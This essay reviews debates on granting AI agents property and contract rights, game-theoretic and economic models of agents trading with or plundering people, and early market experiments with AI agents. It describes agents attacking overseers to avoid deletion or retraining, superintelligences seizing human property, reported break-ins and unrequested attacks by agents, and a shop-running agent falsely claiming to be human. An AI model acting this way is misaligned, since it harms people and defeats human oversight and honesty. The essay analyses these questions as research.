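In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that agents that own property would have a reason to defend everyone's property, because rebelling would put their own savings at risk. In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he explains that agents would earn wages, could refuse work, and could own land or shares as people do. He would not give today's systems these rights, which he thinks make sense only for agents whose goals persist from one task to the next. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

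Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win any resulting war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would make every other owner in the country fear being next. People who expect to lose a business stop investing in it, so even owners who lost nothing would find less to buy. He told Filan that after the Bolsheviks seized Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

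Assadi expects that if a group of powerful agents took everything people owned, other agents would draw the same lesson the other Americans would. This argument doesn't depend on agents liking people or wanting anything people make. People could live off rents and dividends without working.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related case in *Give AIs a stake in the future* (2026). He notes that roughly a fifth of a six-figure American salary goes to old people, most of them strangers to the person paying. Taxpayers put up with this because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse. Patel thinks agents might support people for the same reason, if the taxes were not extreme. People would also start with a lot of leverage because they own the computers, factories and power supplies. An agent that built its own economy in the desert would fall behind agents that leased these things from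 people.

However, pensioners have protections that people might lack when dealing with powerful agents. Pensioners vote, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day. A reader commenting on Patel's essay doubts that any group has ever lost all its economic power and kept its political power. People's leverage would also shrink as agents built their own factories.

It is also unclear why a company would spend a fortune on an agent that could keep its wages. Assadi answered that companies would build only agents they trusted to hand the money over willingly, which would give them a commercial reason to work on alignment (making an agent's goals match its makers' wishes). Filan objected that a company able to do this could align its agents to do whatever it wanted, which would make property rights unnecessary. Assadi replied that later generations of agents may drift away from the values of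 the first, and that the rights would then protect people. As a compromise, the law could give the company a fixed share of each agent's earnings.

### A game with two players

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade between agents and people instead of fear among owners. They consider "moderately powerful" agents, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a fight. Under present law, a company owns such an agent and will want to delete or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. The agent can foresee this and so has a reason to strike first, which people can also foresee, giving them a reason to strike before the agent does.

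Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to permanently disable the other, or leaves the other alone. The numbers in the game measure how well each side does by its own standards.

| Before agents can own and contract | People leave agents alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave people alone | Agents 3,000, people 3,000 | Agents 0, people 5,000 |
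| Agents attack | Agents 5,000, people 0 | Agents 1,000, people 1,000 |

If people keep the peace, the agents get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace too. If people attack, the agents get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the agents either way, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

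Threatening to punish the agents would not help, since they already expect people to shut them down. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose it gave agents who obeyed their owners 1,500 instead of nothing, leaving people with 3,500. Agents would then rather obey than fight, which would get them 1,000, and people would rather exploit the agents than leave them alone, which would get people 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the agents more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000. Agents would also doubt that the right would last, because everything it gave them would come at people's expense.

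Both parties gain from a contract. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since the victim of a breach would be in no position to sue, but courts can enforce small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer drug. Over many years, these deals could be worth far more than anything either side could seize, and an attack would end them. Agents would need the right to make contracts, own what they earned and sue anyone who wronged them.

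To see how this changes the game, suppose lasting peace would bring each side another 3,000 from trade. The figures in this second table are illustrative and do not come from Salib and Goldstein.

| After agents can own and contract | People trade | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trade | Agents 6,000, people 6,000 | Agents 0, people 5,000 |
| Agents attack | Agents 5,000, people 0 | Agents 1,000, people 1,000 |

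Attacking a peaceful partner now leaves the attacker 1,000 worse off than keeping the peace. But a side that expects an attack is still better off attacking too, so war remains possible. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If trade were worth another 30,000 instead of 3,000, about 4 per cent would be enough. Rights to own property and make contracts therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and they help more when the two sides have more to sell each other.

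The tables also leave out time. Seth Herd, a reader of Goldstein's post on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, worried that an agent would trade while it was weak, use the proceeds to grow and attack once it was sure of winning. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading is robust enough to make this less likely than it seems. They add that fines, including fines for amassing too much power, could deter agents that have wealth. Their answer is reasonable as long as the courts are stronger than the agents.

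### A superintelligence that needs zinc

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) borrows Bostrom's paperclip-making superintelligence, which needs zinc that people own and gives no weight to their welfare. He starts with a case in which people can still punish the superintelligence and then makes their position steadily worse.

In the basic model, the superintelligence either buys zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can let the theft go, or take the zinc back and punish the thief, for example by limiting its electricity. The superintelligence will buy if being punished is worse for it than paying the market price, and if punishing it is better for people than putting up with the theft. If recovering $1 million worth of zinc would cost $2 million, people will not bother, and the superintelligence will know it can steal without being punished.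 This version assumes very little about the value of human output, since people only need to own something the superintelligence wants.

Thompson next supposes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, and that people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. It can take all the zinc at once, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Suppose that taking everything brings it 100 this year, but that people then leave and it gets only 10 a year afterwards. Skimming brings it 40 every year. Let *d* be the value it puts today on one unit of income next year. It will skim if

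*d* × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

which means that *d* must be at least two-thirds. The left side is what it loses next year by driving people away, discounted for the delay, and the right side is what it gains now by taking everything. If *d* is 0.9, skimming is worth 400 over the long run and taking everything is worth 190. If *d* is 0.5, the figures are 80 and 110, so it takes everything. Human output has to be worth collecting year after year for this to work, and people have to be able to take much of it with them.

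People might be unable to leave for a rival, perhaps because the rivals collude or because one has outgrown the rest, like Nozick's dominant protection agency. Thompson thinks a monopolist would still tax people rather than take everything, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. He takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' prosperity. The same inequality as before must hold, but income now drops to 10 because people stop producing rather than because they leave. Nothing else protects people from the monopolist, so they are safe only as long as it wants what they produce.

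Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and its lifespan has no natural limit. But an agent that expects a newer model to replace it next year has little reason to be patient, however long it could live in principle.

In the last case, the superintelligence gets only one chance to take from people, so it has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the machine wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait. It will do this if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as ignoring people and using its effort elsewhere. For example, if the zinc will be worth 20 on delivery and the alternative is worth 15 now, the machine must value one unit of later income at no less than 0.75 units now. Otherwise it ignores people, who continue to produce only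 enough to live on. Thompson adapted this model from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. It assumes that people can produce something the machine can't get elsewhere with less effort, and that they all hold back production together.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if punishment, escape and patience all fail at once. This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful agent with the wrong goals must take everything, but it is much less encouraging about markets. When the superintelligence has rivals or a monopoly, it never trades, because skimming or taxing always yields more. Thompson accepts that a monopolist might even keep people as slaves, and feed and educate them only because that made them more productive. In both cases, self-interest leads the superintelligence to take less than it could, but a ban on coercion is supposed to stop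 it from taking anything by force.

### Leaving people out

Agents might protect one another's property without protecting people's. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post that argues against the idea that today's shareholders will own galaxies, accepts that many agents could find it useful to respect one another's property. But people would not be part of that agreement. Filan made a similar point to Assadi, that if agents took property only from owners who produced nothing, the agents that did useful work would seem to have nothing to fear.

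Assadi replied that the agents would not be useful forever. Suppose there are three kinds of agent, with A the weakest and C the strongest. The A agents have jobs today, but better models will eventually make them obsolete, and then they will live on their savings, just like people. They therefore have a reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob those who are no longer useful. The C agents may never become obsolete, but they employ A and B agents, who might strike or demand higher pay if they thought they would be robbed next.

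Filan answered that the C agents could seize the weaker agents' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker agents might threaten to destroy the computers first, though neither claimed to know how hard it would be to destroy a future computer. Assadi also thought that small, cheap systems may always be best for simple jobs.

Assadi's reply works better against a rule that allows taking from anyone who is useless than against one that allows taking from humans, because an agent that becomes obsolete would still not be human, so the second rule would not apply to it. He answers that most natural dividing lines between groups do not lead to war, and that agents will probably join the economy gradually, in organisations that mix them with people. Denying agents rights would make the line between them and people matter more. He accepts that people would be in more danger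 if a powerful society of agents appeared suddenly. He puts the chance that AI will cause an explosion in capability by improving its own software at 5 to 10 per cent, and acknowledges that the estimates behind such forecasts are very noisy.

One of Assadi's historical cases also counts against his theory. In the nineteenth century the United States government broke its treaties with the Cherokees, took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars with them got worse. But his theory predicts that other owners will also fear for their property, and there is little sign that white settlers did. They evidently understood that the government was taking land from one group and not from everyone.

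The danger grows if agents are good at coordinating, because they might agree to take from people once and never from one another. Agents that own property would then have no reason to fear losing it. Assadi replies that greater intelligence does not remove two obstacles to agreement: each side hides information, and neither can bind itself to keep its promises later. Reading each other's code would not solve these problems, because neural networks are opaque even to the agents that run on them. If the agents jointly built a machine to enforce their agreement, one of them could hide a back door in it.

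Coordination among agents will probably remain difficult, but they would not need to coordinate perfectly to rob people safely. They would need a believable promise not to rob one another afterwards. That promise would be easier to check than most, because any agent that was robbed would know at once that another had broken it.

The fear of being next also depends on news of an attack reaching others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not hear of it for millions of years. Owners that far away could hardly respond in time to deter it.

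### When people cost more than they produce

If agents act together, each agent's fear of becoming the next target no longer protects people, who then have to rely on being worth trading with. Salib and Goldstein's argument allows for agents acting together, since their game already treats all agents as one player, but it still depends on trade.

Herd argued that people would soon have nothing to sell, because a company could manufacture a new worker for any job as it would any other product. Salib replied that trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up least by doing a job. An agent that wanted only to find prime numbers might use every spare chip to find them and pay people to maintain its servers, perhaps with a vaccine that cost it almost nothing to make. He conceded that this depends on what the agent is short of. He wrote that "we may be doomed" if covering the whole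 Earth in solar panels were by far the cheapest way to get more computing power.

Thompson's inequality shows how serious this concession is. In the earlier example, the superintelligence got 10 a year after taking everything from people. Suppose it instead got 50 a year from the land, water and energy that people had been using, with nobody living there. That is more than the 40 it could collect by taxing people. For taxation to be the better choice, *d* would have to be at least 60 divided by 50, or 1.2, which is impossible for an agent that values income next year less than income now. Greater patience would increase the advantage of taking everything. With *d* at 0.9, taking everything would be worth 550 and taxing people only 400.

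Thompson rules this case out in his ranking of the payoffs, where he assumes that a machine always gets less from plundering people than from taxing them. Like Salib, he defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. That argument supports the claim that human work would be worth something, but not that it would be worth more than the land people live on. Thompson also discusses a machine that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, such as by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but they would first need something that it wanted and could not simply take.

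Assadi's version still holds if human work is lost, but rising land values could weaken it, because the more valuable people's land becomes, the more the agents would gain by agreeing to divide it among themselves.

### Entries in a database

*On Owning Galaxies* makes the more basic objection that property rights are "entries in government databases", not facts that a machine must respect. A chief executive with a superintelligence that obeyed only him would probably not resign just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. The Aztecs owned a wealth of gold, and the Spanish took it because they had the power to. Even an agent that respected the letter of the law could probably find a way to make people sign everything over.

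Assadi could reply that the records don't restrain anyone by themselves in Alaska either. They matter because owners use them to predict what other owners will do, and agents that held property would use them the same way. He notes that when powerful groups have taken from weaker ones, the two have often had no legal system in common, which fits the Aztecs. This is a fair answer about databases, but it doesn't explain what would protect a person whom an agent has talked into signing, since a sale that looks voluntary doesn't frighten other owners.

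The writer Scott Alexander argued in a comment on the post that property could survive. Companies already train their systems to follow a written specification that includes obeying the law. If that training keeps working as the systems become more capable, today's institutions could develop into later ones and money could keep its value, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Alexander presented this as one possibility among many and agreed that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". His argument therefore applies to obedient agents, whereas Assadi, Thompson, and Salib and Goldstein rely on property or trade to restrain disobedient ones.

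Agents might also take people's property slowly. *Dos Capital* describes heavy taxes on wealth as the "nice" case of not respecting private property. Owners pay such taxes today without abandoning their businesses. If agents controlled the government, they could raise the tax on idle owners a little each year until people had nothing left, and no single increase would cause as much alarm as seizing Alaska would.

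### What today's agents do

Some current AI agents have exceeded the limits people set for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September 2026, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model.

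These incidents are a good reason not to assume that agents will respect boundaries by default. They provide very little evidence about agents that own property, because none of these agents had wages or savings to lose. Assadi would expect agents without property to have little reason to hold back, while a critic would expect them to behave the same way whatever they owned. An experiment could help separate these explanations by giving some agents earnings they could spend on their own goals and would forfeit if they broke the rules. But those agents would still be weaker than the people running it, so the experiment would mostly test Thompson's basic model, in which people can punish theft.

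## Whether bargaining can handle externalities, public goods and scattered knowledge

Agents that never stole or threatened anyone could still miss deals that would leave everyone better off. The simplest reason is that each side knows something the other doesn't and often gains by hiding it.

### Two traders with secrets

Suppose a factory would like to buy a farm's water right. The right is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1,200 to the farm, and the same is true for the factory. Each knows only its own figure. Ideally, the right would change hands whenever it was worth more to the factory. This would happen half the time, with an average gain of $400 per trade, so the average gain over all cases would be $200. Economists usually let the values run from 0 to 1, which makes the average gain 1/6.

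Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no voluntary procedure can do this well. Their theorem applies when the two values are independent, their ranges overlap and any value within each range is possible. A procedure then cannot meet all three of these conditions without money from outside:

- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
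- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value.
- The right changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

The difficulty is that honest reporting requires a subsidy. The factory will understate its value if that lowers the price it pays. One remedy is to charge it whatever value the farm reports, much as the auction for processor time charged the winner the second-highest bid. For the farm to be honest too, it would have to receive whatever value the factory reports. If the right is worth $480 to the farm and $720 to the factory, the factory pays $480, the farm receives $720, and somebody else has to supply the missing $240. The subsidy averages $200, which is the entire average gain from ideal trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

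Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the factory's value exceeds the farm's by at least $300, or 1/4 on the usual scale. The average gain is then $168.75, or 9/64, which is about 84 per cent of the ideal. A very simple procedure can achieve this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the factory's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out how each side would shade its price. A farm that values the right at $480 asks for $620, and a factory that values it at $720 offers $580, so they don't trade. A factory that valued it at $840 would have offered $660 and bought it for $640.

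This procedure misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales but loses only 16 per cent of the possible gains, because the sales it misses are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains. That is a modest loss in return for leaving both sides free to refuse.

### What better agents could change

Faster negotiators would not recover the missing 16 per cent, because the theorem covers every bargaining procedure, including one with a thousand rounds in five seconds. If each side told its true value to a machine that then carried out the strategy that side would have used, the result would be the same. Neither side would gain by lying, because the machine would then play a worse strategy on its behalf. Any procedure is therefore equivalent to one in which both sides report their values once, and the theorem limits what such reports can achieve.

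Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describes private information as a fundamental transaction cost in Coase's tradition. Cheap computing does not lower this cost. Goldstein and Salib call externalities "just bargaining failures" and expect them to shrink as AI lowers transaction costs, but they acknowledge that information failures can persist even when those costs are low.

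Hartwich and colleagues think machine-only economies could come close to Pareto efficiency, although they see many open questions. One of their conditions is perfect information, which they define as equal access to the price, volume and quality of every good. A shared register could list the water's saltiness and last week's prices, but it would not include the lowest sum the farm would accept.

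Agents might do better if they could prove what they know. Suppose the factory's agent can open the firm's accounts to a program both sides trust, to prove what the water is worth to the firm. A factory with a low value would do this to get a low price. The farm's agent could then assume that any factory that kept quiet had a higher value, which would give the factory with the next-lowest value a reason to open its accounts, and so on up the range. Once the values were no longer private, the theorem would not apply.

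This would work best for businesses whose valuations can be calculated from their records. A family's agent could prove that a child has asthma, or what the family told it to ask for, but not how much the family minds the trucks. If the family knew its agent would disclose everything, it would also have a reason to mislead the agent.

Competition is a more familiar remedy. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. If 500 farms sell water to 50 factories, a farm that asks too much will usually lose the sale, so a busy market in water rights should waste very little. For goods that people share, however, efficiency usually falls as the number of people grows.

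### Ten neighbours, then ten thousand

In the earlier example, a factory had the right to pollute and its smoke cost each of ten neighbours 15. Suppose the factory will fit a filter if paid 70, and the neighbours agree to split the payment in proportion to the harm each reports. If they all report 15, each pays 7 and ends up 8 better off.

If one neighbour reports a harm of only 5, the reports add up to 140 and the filter still looks worth buying, but her share of the cost falls to 2.5 and everyone else's rises to 7.5. If all ten do the same, the reports add up to only 50, nobody buys the filter and each neighbour keeps losing 15. A delegate that served her faithfully would make the same low report, so the loyalty that Krier worries about securing makes this problem worse.

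If the neighbours instead held a right to clean air, each would exaggerate the harm to get more compensation, and any of them could hold out for a huge payment. Lehrer and Neeman (2000) observe in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* that the only thing discouraging such lies is the chance that a lie will prevent a deal the liar wants. That chance is appreciable among ten people but negligible among ten thousand.

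Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person's value is private and independent of the others'. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the probability that the group says yes when yes is the right answer falls towards zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the right answer.

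Suppose a plant would bring a town $8 per resident, and its smoke would cost each resident either $10 or nothing, with equal chances. The average harm is $5, so in a town of 10,000 the plant is almost certainly worth having. But the residents who suffer will not agree for less than $10, and nobody can tell them from residents who falsely claim to suffer. The plant would have to pay everyone $10, which is more than the $8 per resident it brings in, so it would not open.

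The history of American oil fields suggests that this happens in practice. Owners who drill into the same field waste less oil if they run it as a single unit, and they have long broadly agreed on this. Lehrer and Neeman cite a finding by the economists Libecap and Wiggins that as late as 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, owners had not fully unified as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas. Such reforms went more slowly where there were more owners and where owners were less certain about each other's costs and benefits.

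The theorem assumes that people's values are independent, but Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, points out that they often aren't, for instance when residents have all read the same study of the smoke. A mediator can then check each report against the others. In his model, a large town can reach the efficient decision, but the best scheme pays residents who report harm only if every other resident reports it too. Residents who are not harmed think this extremely unlikely, so they have little reason to lie. Harmed residents get a tiny chance of an enormous payment, which few of them would regard as compensation.

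Lehrer and Neeman are more pessimistic about groups in which people know something about their neighbours but little about strangers, and in which the bargaining procedure treats everyone alike. As such a group grows, the result of bargaining stops depending on what its members want. Either nothing changes, or the procedure becomes coercive and overrides at least some people's rights.

Coercion can solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who designed procedures that are efficient without a subsidy, though some people may expect to lose by taking part. In the town, a majority could admit the plant and pay each resident $8. The residents harmed by the smoke would be $2 worse off and the others $8 better off. The town would need to know only the average harm, but if that turned out to be $9, it would have overruled some residents and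 become poorer as a result.

### Pledges that bind only if others pledge

The usual voluntary remedy is an assurance contract, in which people's pledges bind them only if enough others pledge too. Suppose each of the ten neighbours is asked to pledge 7 towards the filter, and the pledges count only if all ten sign. Anyone who refuses blocks the filter and goes on losing 15, so everyone has a good reason to sign.

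This works because the smoke harms every neighbour equally. If one neighbour loses only 4 instead of 15, she will refuse to pay 7 and there will be no filter. The organiser could ask her for 3, but then the others would also claim small losses. The organiser could instead accept nine pledges of 8, but then each neighbour would prefer to be the one who doesn't sign. In a town of 10,000 households with a target of 9,000 pledges, a household's pledge makes a difference only if exactly 8,999 others sign.

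Brennan and Freiman would add a bonus, paid to everyone who pledged if the target is missed. But if a project needs 1,000 pledges of $100 and gets 999, a bonus of $10 each costs the organiser $9,990. To avoid that, the organiser has to set a target people will meet, which requires knowing what the project is worth to them.

Agents could make these contracts more common, since they could draft them in seconds, try out different targets and collect the money automatically. This would help when people hold back because they don't trust others to pay, but would do little when they hope others will pay instead. The limits that Mailath and Postlewaite found also apply, because nobody has to pledge.

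Two kinds of shared good are easier to fund. One is a good that a seller can keep people from using. A town's agents could sell flood warnings by subscription, and in a large town the service can be almost sure to cover its costs if enough people value it. But it leaves out people who can't or won't pay, even though including them would cost nothing. The agents couldn't sell a levee this way, because it protects every house behind it.

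Some public goods, such as scientific discoveries, cost the same however many people benefit. Goldstein and Salib note that the cost per person falls as the population grows, so even a small contribution from each beneficiary may be enough to fund the good. They accept that some discoveries would still need subsidies, patents or prizes.

### When everyone is a neighbour

A danger to the whole world is the hardest externality to bargain over. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from the AI system in the insurance example, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. At $1 million a life, that risk costs each of 8 billion people $100. If each paid $2, they could offer the company $16 billion to stop, and each would be $98 better off. But if enough others pay, someone who keeps the $2 is just as safe as someone who pays.

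Even if the money came in, a second company could start a similar project hoping to be paid to abandon it. People would also disagree about the odds, and so about how much to offer.

Giving everyone a right to refuse the risk would not solve this, since any one of 8 billion people could then block the project or demand a fortune to agree. The law also could not rely on damages afterwards, as it can with the factory's smoke, because no one would be alive to claim them.

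Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that slows down loses business to its rivals. An engineer who resigns in protest makes a difference only to the extent that her replacement is less able. Everyone in an industry could therefore think it was heading for disaster and be willing to earn less for a safer world, but still carry on.

A pact among a few leading companies would be much easier to negotiate than one among billions of people. But each company would gain most by staying out while the others slowed down, and companies that agreed on a pace could also use the pact to fix prices. Governments can forbid the project within their own borders, as Krier would have them do with deadly pathogens. Across borders, they face some of the same temptations as the companies. Governments have cleaned up city air fairly well, but that harm was local, visible and easy to measure. With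 a risky AI project, the benefits come now and any harm would come later, and experts disagree about how large the risk is.

Goldstein and Salib reply to such worries that externalities almost never affect everyone everywhere, and that those most likely to do so are beneficial, such as discoveries. The reply is right about traffic and noise, which affect mainly people nearby, and it is a good reason not to reject bargaining in general. It is much less reassuring about extinction, because a single harmful exception would be enough to cause it.

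### What prices are good for

Some knowledge stays scattered even though nobody is hiding it. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. People often can't put such knowledge into words, and it may be out of date before it reaches a central office.

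Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. If the price of water rises from $200 to $300 a megalitre, a farmer doesn't need to know whether a reservoir has leaked or a factory has won a large order. He waters his least valuable field less, and the water he saves goes to someone who needs it more.

Hayek was answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had proposed that a planning board could set prices. Ludwig von Mises had already argued in 1920 that without real trade in land and machinery, planners would have no meaningful prices to calculate with. In 1968 Hayek made the stronger claim that some of the relevant information doesn't exist until people compete. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) applies this to AI planners, arguing that competitive bidding creates prices, so they don't exist beforehand for a computer to collect.

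### Could an AI plan instead?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think Hayek's argument depends partly on two limits that AI is removing. The first is that people could not pass on their local knowledge, but software can now extract much of it from sales records, sensors and recordings of skilled workers. The second is that no single mind could use so much information, since conscious human reasoning may handle as little as 60 bits a second.

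Their model compares a headquarters that owns several cafés with managers who own their own. A manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if she quarrels with headquarters, so she puts more effort into learning local tastes. If that knowledge can't leave her head, she should own the café. If it can, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

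*N* is the number of cafés and *K* is how many of them headquarters can track. λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. Suppose there are nine similar cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can track only three of them, λ has to exceed 3.75. If AI lets headquarters track all nine, the threshold falls to 1.25.

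Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in handling rare cases and unusual tastes, and that some decisions must be made quickly on the spot, but they expect such situations to become a smaller part of the economy. They also warn that concentrated economic power can turn into political power.

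This is good evidence that computers help large firms run more by command. It is weaker evidence for planning a whole economy, because Walmart still buys from competing suppliers and sells to shoppers who can go elsewhere, and its planners rely on market prices. Miller and Drexler expected areas of central direction within a larger market, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model gives reasons to expect those areas to be larger.

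Goldstein and Salib answer the case for AI planning by distinguishing how markets combine information from how they draw it out of people. AI may well learn to combine information without markets. But markets draw information out by making people choose among real goods at real prices, and it is not clear how AI could replace that. The households in the local electricity market said they would pay extra for green power but never bid extra for it, so a planner relying on what they said would have bought the wrong power. Goldstein and Salib add that even a planner who knew everything could not make a Pareto improvement on a market that was already working perfectly, though it might reach the same result more cheaply.

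Their answer is convincing for bread or irrigation water, which people buy for themselves. It is much less convincing for the levee, because nobody buys a levee alone and everyone asked to contribute has reason to understate what it is worth to them. Replacing the market with a planner would therefore lose little information about the levee's value. Residents would have the same reason to mislead a planner, but a planner with the power to tax could act on a rough estimate without waiting for everyone to agree.

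### Prices that agents set between themselves

A market run by agents might also lose some of what Hayek valued. Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* argues that two agents following fixed instructions can only settle on a price their instructions already implied. On this view, such trading is closer to central planning than to a market. The article also argues that agents that score suppliers by a formula encourage them to improve their scores instead of their goods.

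The argument goes too far, because the farm's agent knows what the farm will accept and the factory's agent knows what the factory will pay, but nobody knows both. When they agree on a price, they use scattered knowledge in the way Hayek described in 1945. If each agent knew everything about the other, they would never miss a worthwhile deal, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem would not arise.

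The worry is more reasonable for the kind of discovery Hayek described in 1968. A farmer who sees water selling for $300 may realise he could grow olives instead of rice and sell most of his share. His agent, with orders to sell any water the rice doesn't need, would never suggest this. A better agent might, but the farmer would still have to decide whether he wanted to grow olives. The blog Knowledge Problem expects that once agents handle the transactions, the bottleneck will be people's ability to work out and express what they want.

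Agents' mistakes could also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh explain that mistakes do little harm in a large market if they are independent and average out to zero. Suppose agents for 1,000 households bid for a fixed amount of water, and each misjudges what its household would pay by up to $20 in either direction. The errors mostly cancel out. But if all the agents run on the same model, and it overestimates every household by $20, the price will be $20 too high. A household couldn't detect the error by comparing its agent's bid with the neighbours', because their bids would be too high as well.

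## How AI agents have behaved in markets so far

Researchers have begun to test some of these arguments by letting AI agents trade, usually in simulated markets but sometimes with real goods. The results so far are mixed, even for tasks much simpler than sharing a river.

### Finding someone to trade with

In the simplest test, every agent has one good and wants another. Rohit and Imas, in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, let each agent take one action per round and checked whether it ended up with what it wanted. Finding a match is difficult. Suppose one agent has apples and wants bread, another has bread and wants cloth, and a third has cloth and wants apples. No two of them can satisfy each other by swapping, but a three-way exchange would satisfy everyone.

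Barter worked well with very few agents, but with 8 to 12 of them the success rate fell below 50 per cent. Two agents form one possible pair, eight form 28 and twelve form 66, and the number of possible longer chains of trades grows even faster. A central planner helped slightly. Letting agents write IOUs didn't help much either, and the IOUs never began to circulate as money, although the agents could explain why that would be sensible. When Rohit and Imas supplied an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in money, every agent got what it wanted. With eight agents, this took only 46 messages.

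These agents had plenty of time and little reason to deceive one another, but they still needed an institution they did not invent. This counts against the view that efficient deals will follow once negotiating is easy. But the exchange introduced money and a central meeting place together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The exchange also worked without friction, and the essay doesn't name the models.

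Rohit and Imas connect the planner's poor result to Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. The connection seems mistaken, because a short conventional program could solve the problem facing a planner that knows what each of 12 agents has and wants. The result probably reflects the weakness of these particular agents more than the limits of planning.

Real markets also require agents to search, ask questions and haggle. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market for studying this whole process, in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Because the customers and businesses are invented, researchers can measure how much the customers gain and test how easily a business can manipulate the customers' agents.

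### Running a shop

Real customers can be harder for an agent to deal with than simulated ones. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic told it to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business.

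The Decoder reports that the business later became profitable with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, after it had expanded to New York and London. The agents still made legal errors, gave in to manipulation and tended to be too friendly. The company had improved the agents' tools as well as the models, so it is hard to say which change made the business profitable. The customers were also unusual, since some enjoyed provoking the shopkeeper.

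Andon Labs, the safety-testing company that helped to set up the shop, has run similar businesses elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in revenue. A friendly shopkeeper that gives away tungsten cubes loses its owner only a little money, but a delegate with the same weakness that managed a town's water could give it away to anyone who asked persistently enough.

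### Stronger and weaker bargainers

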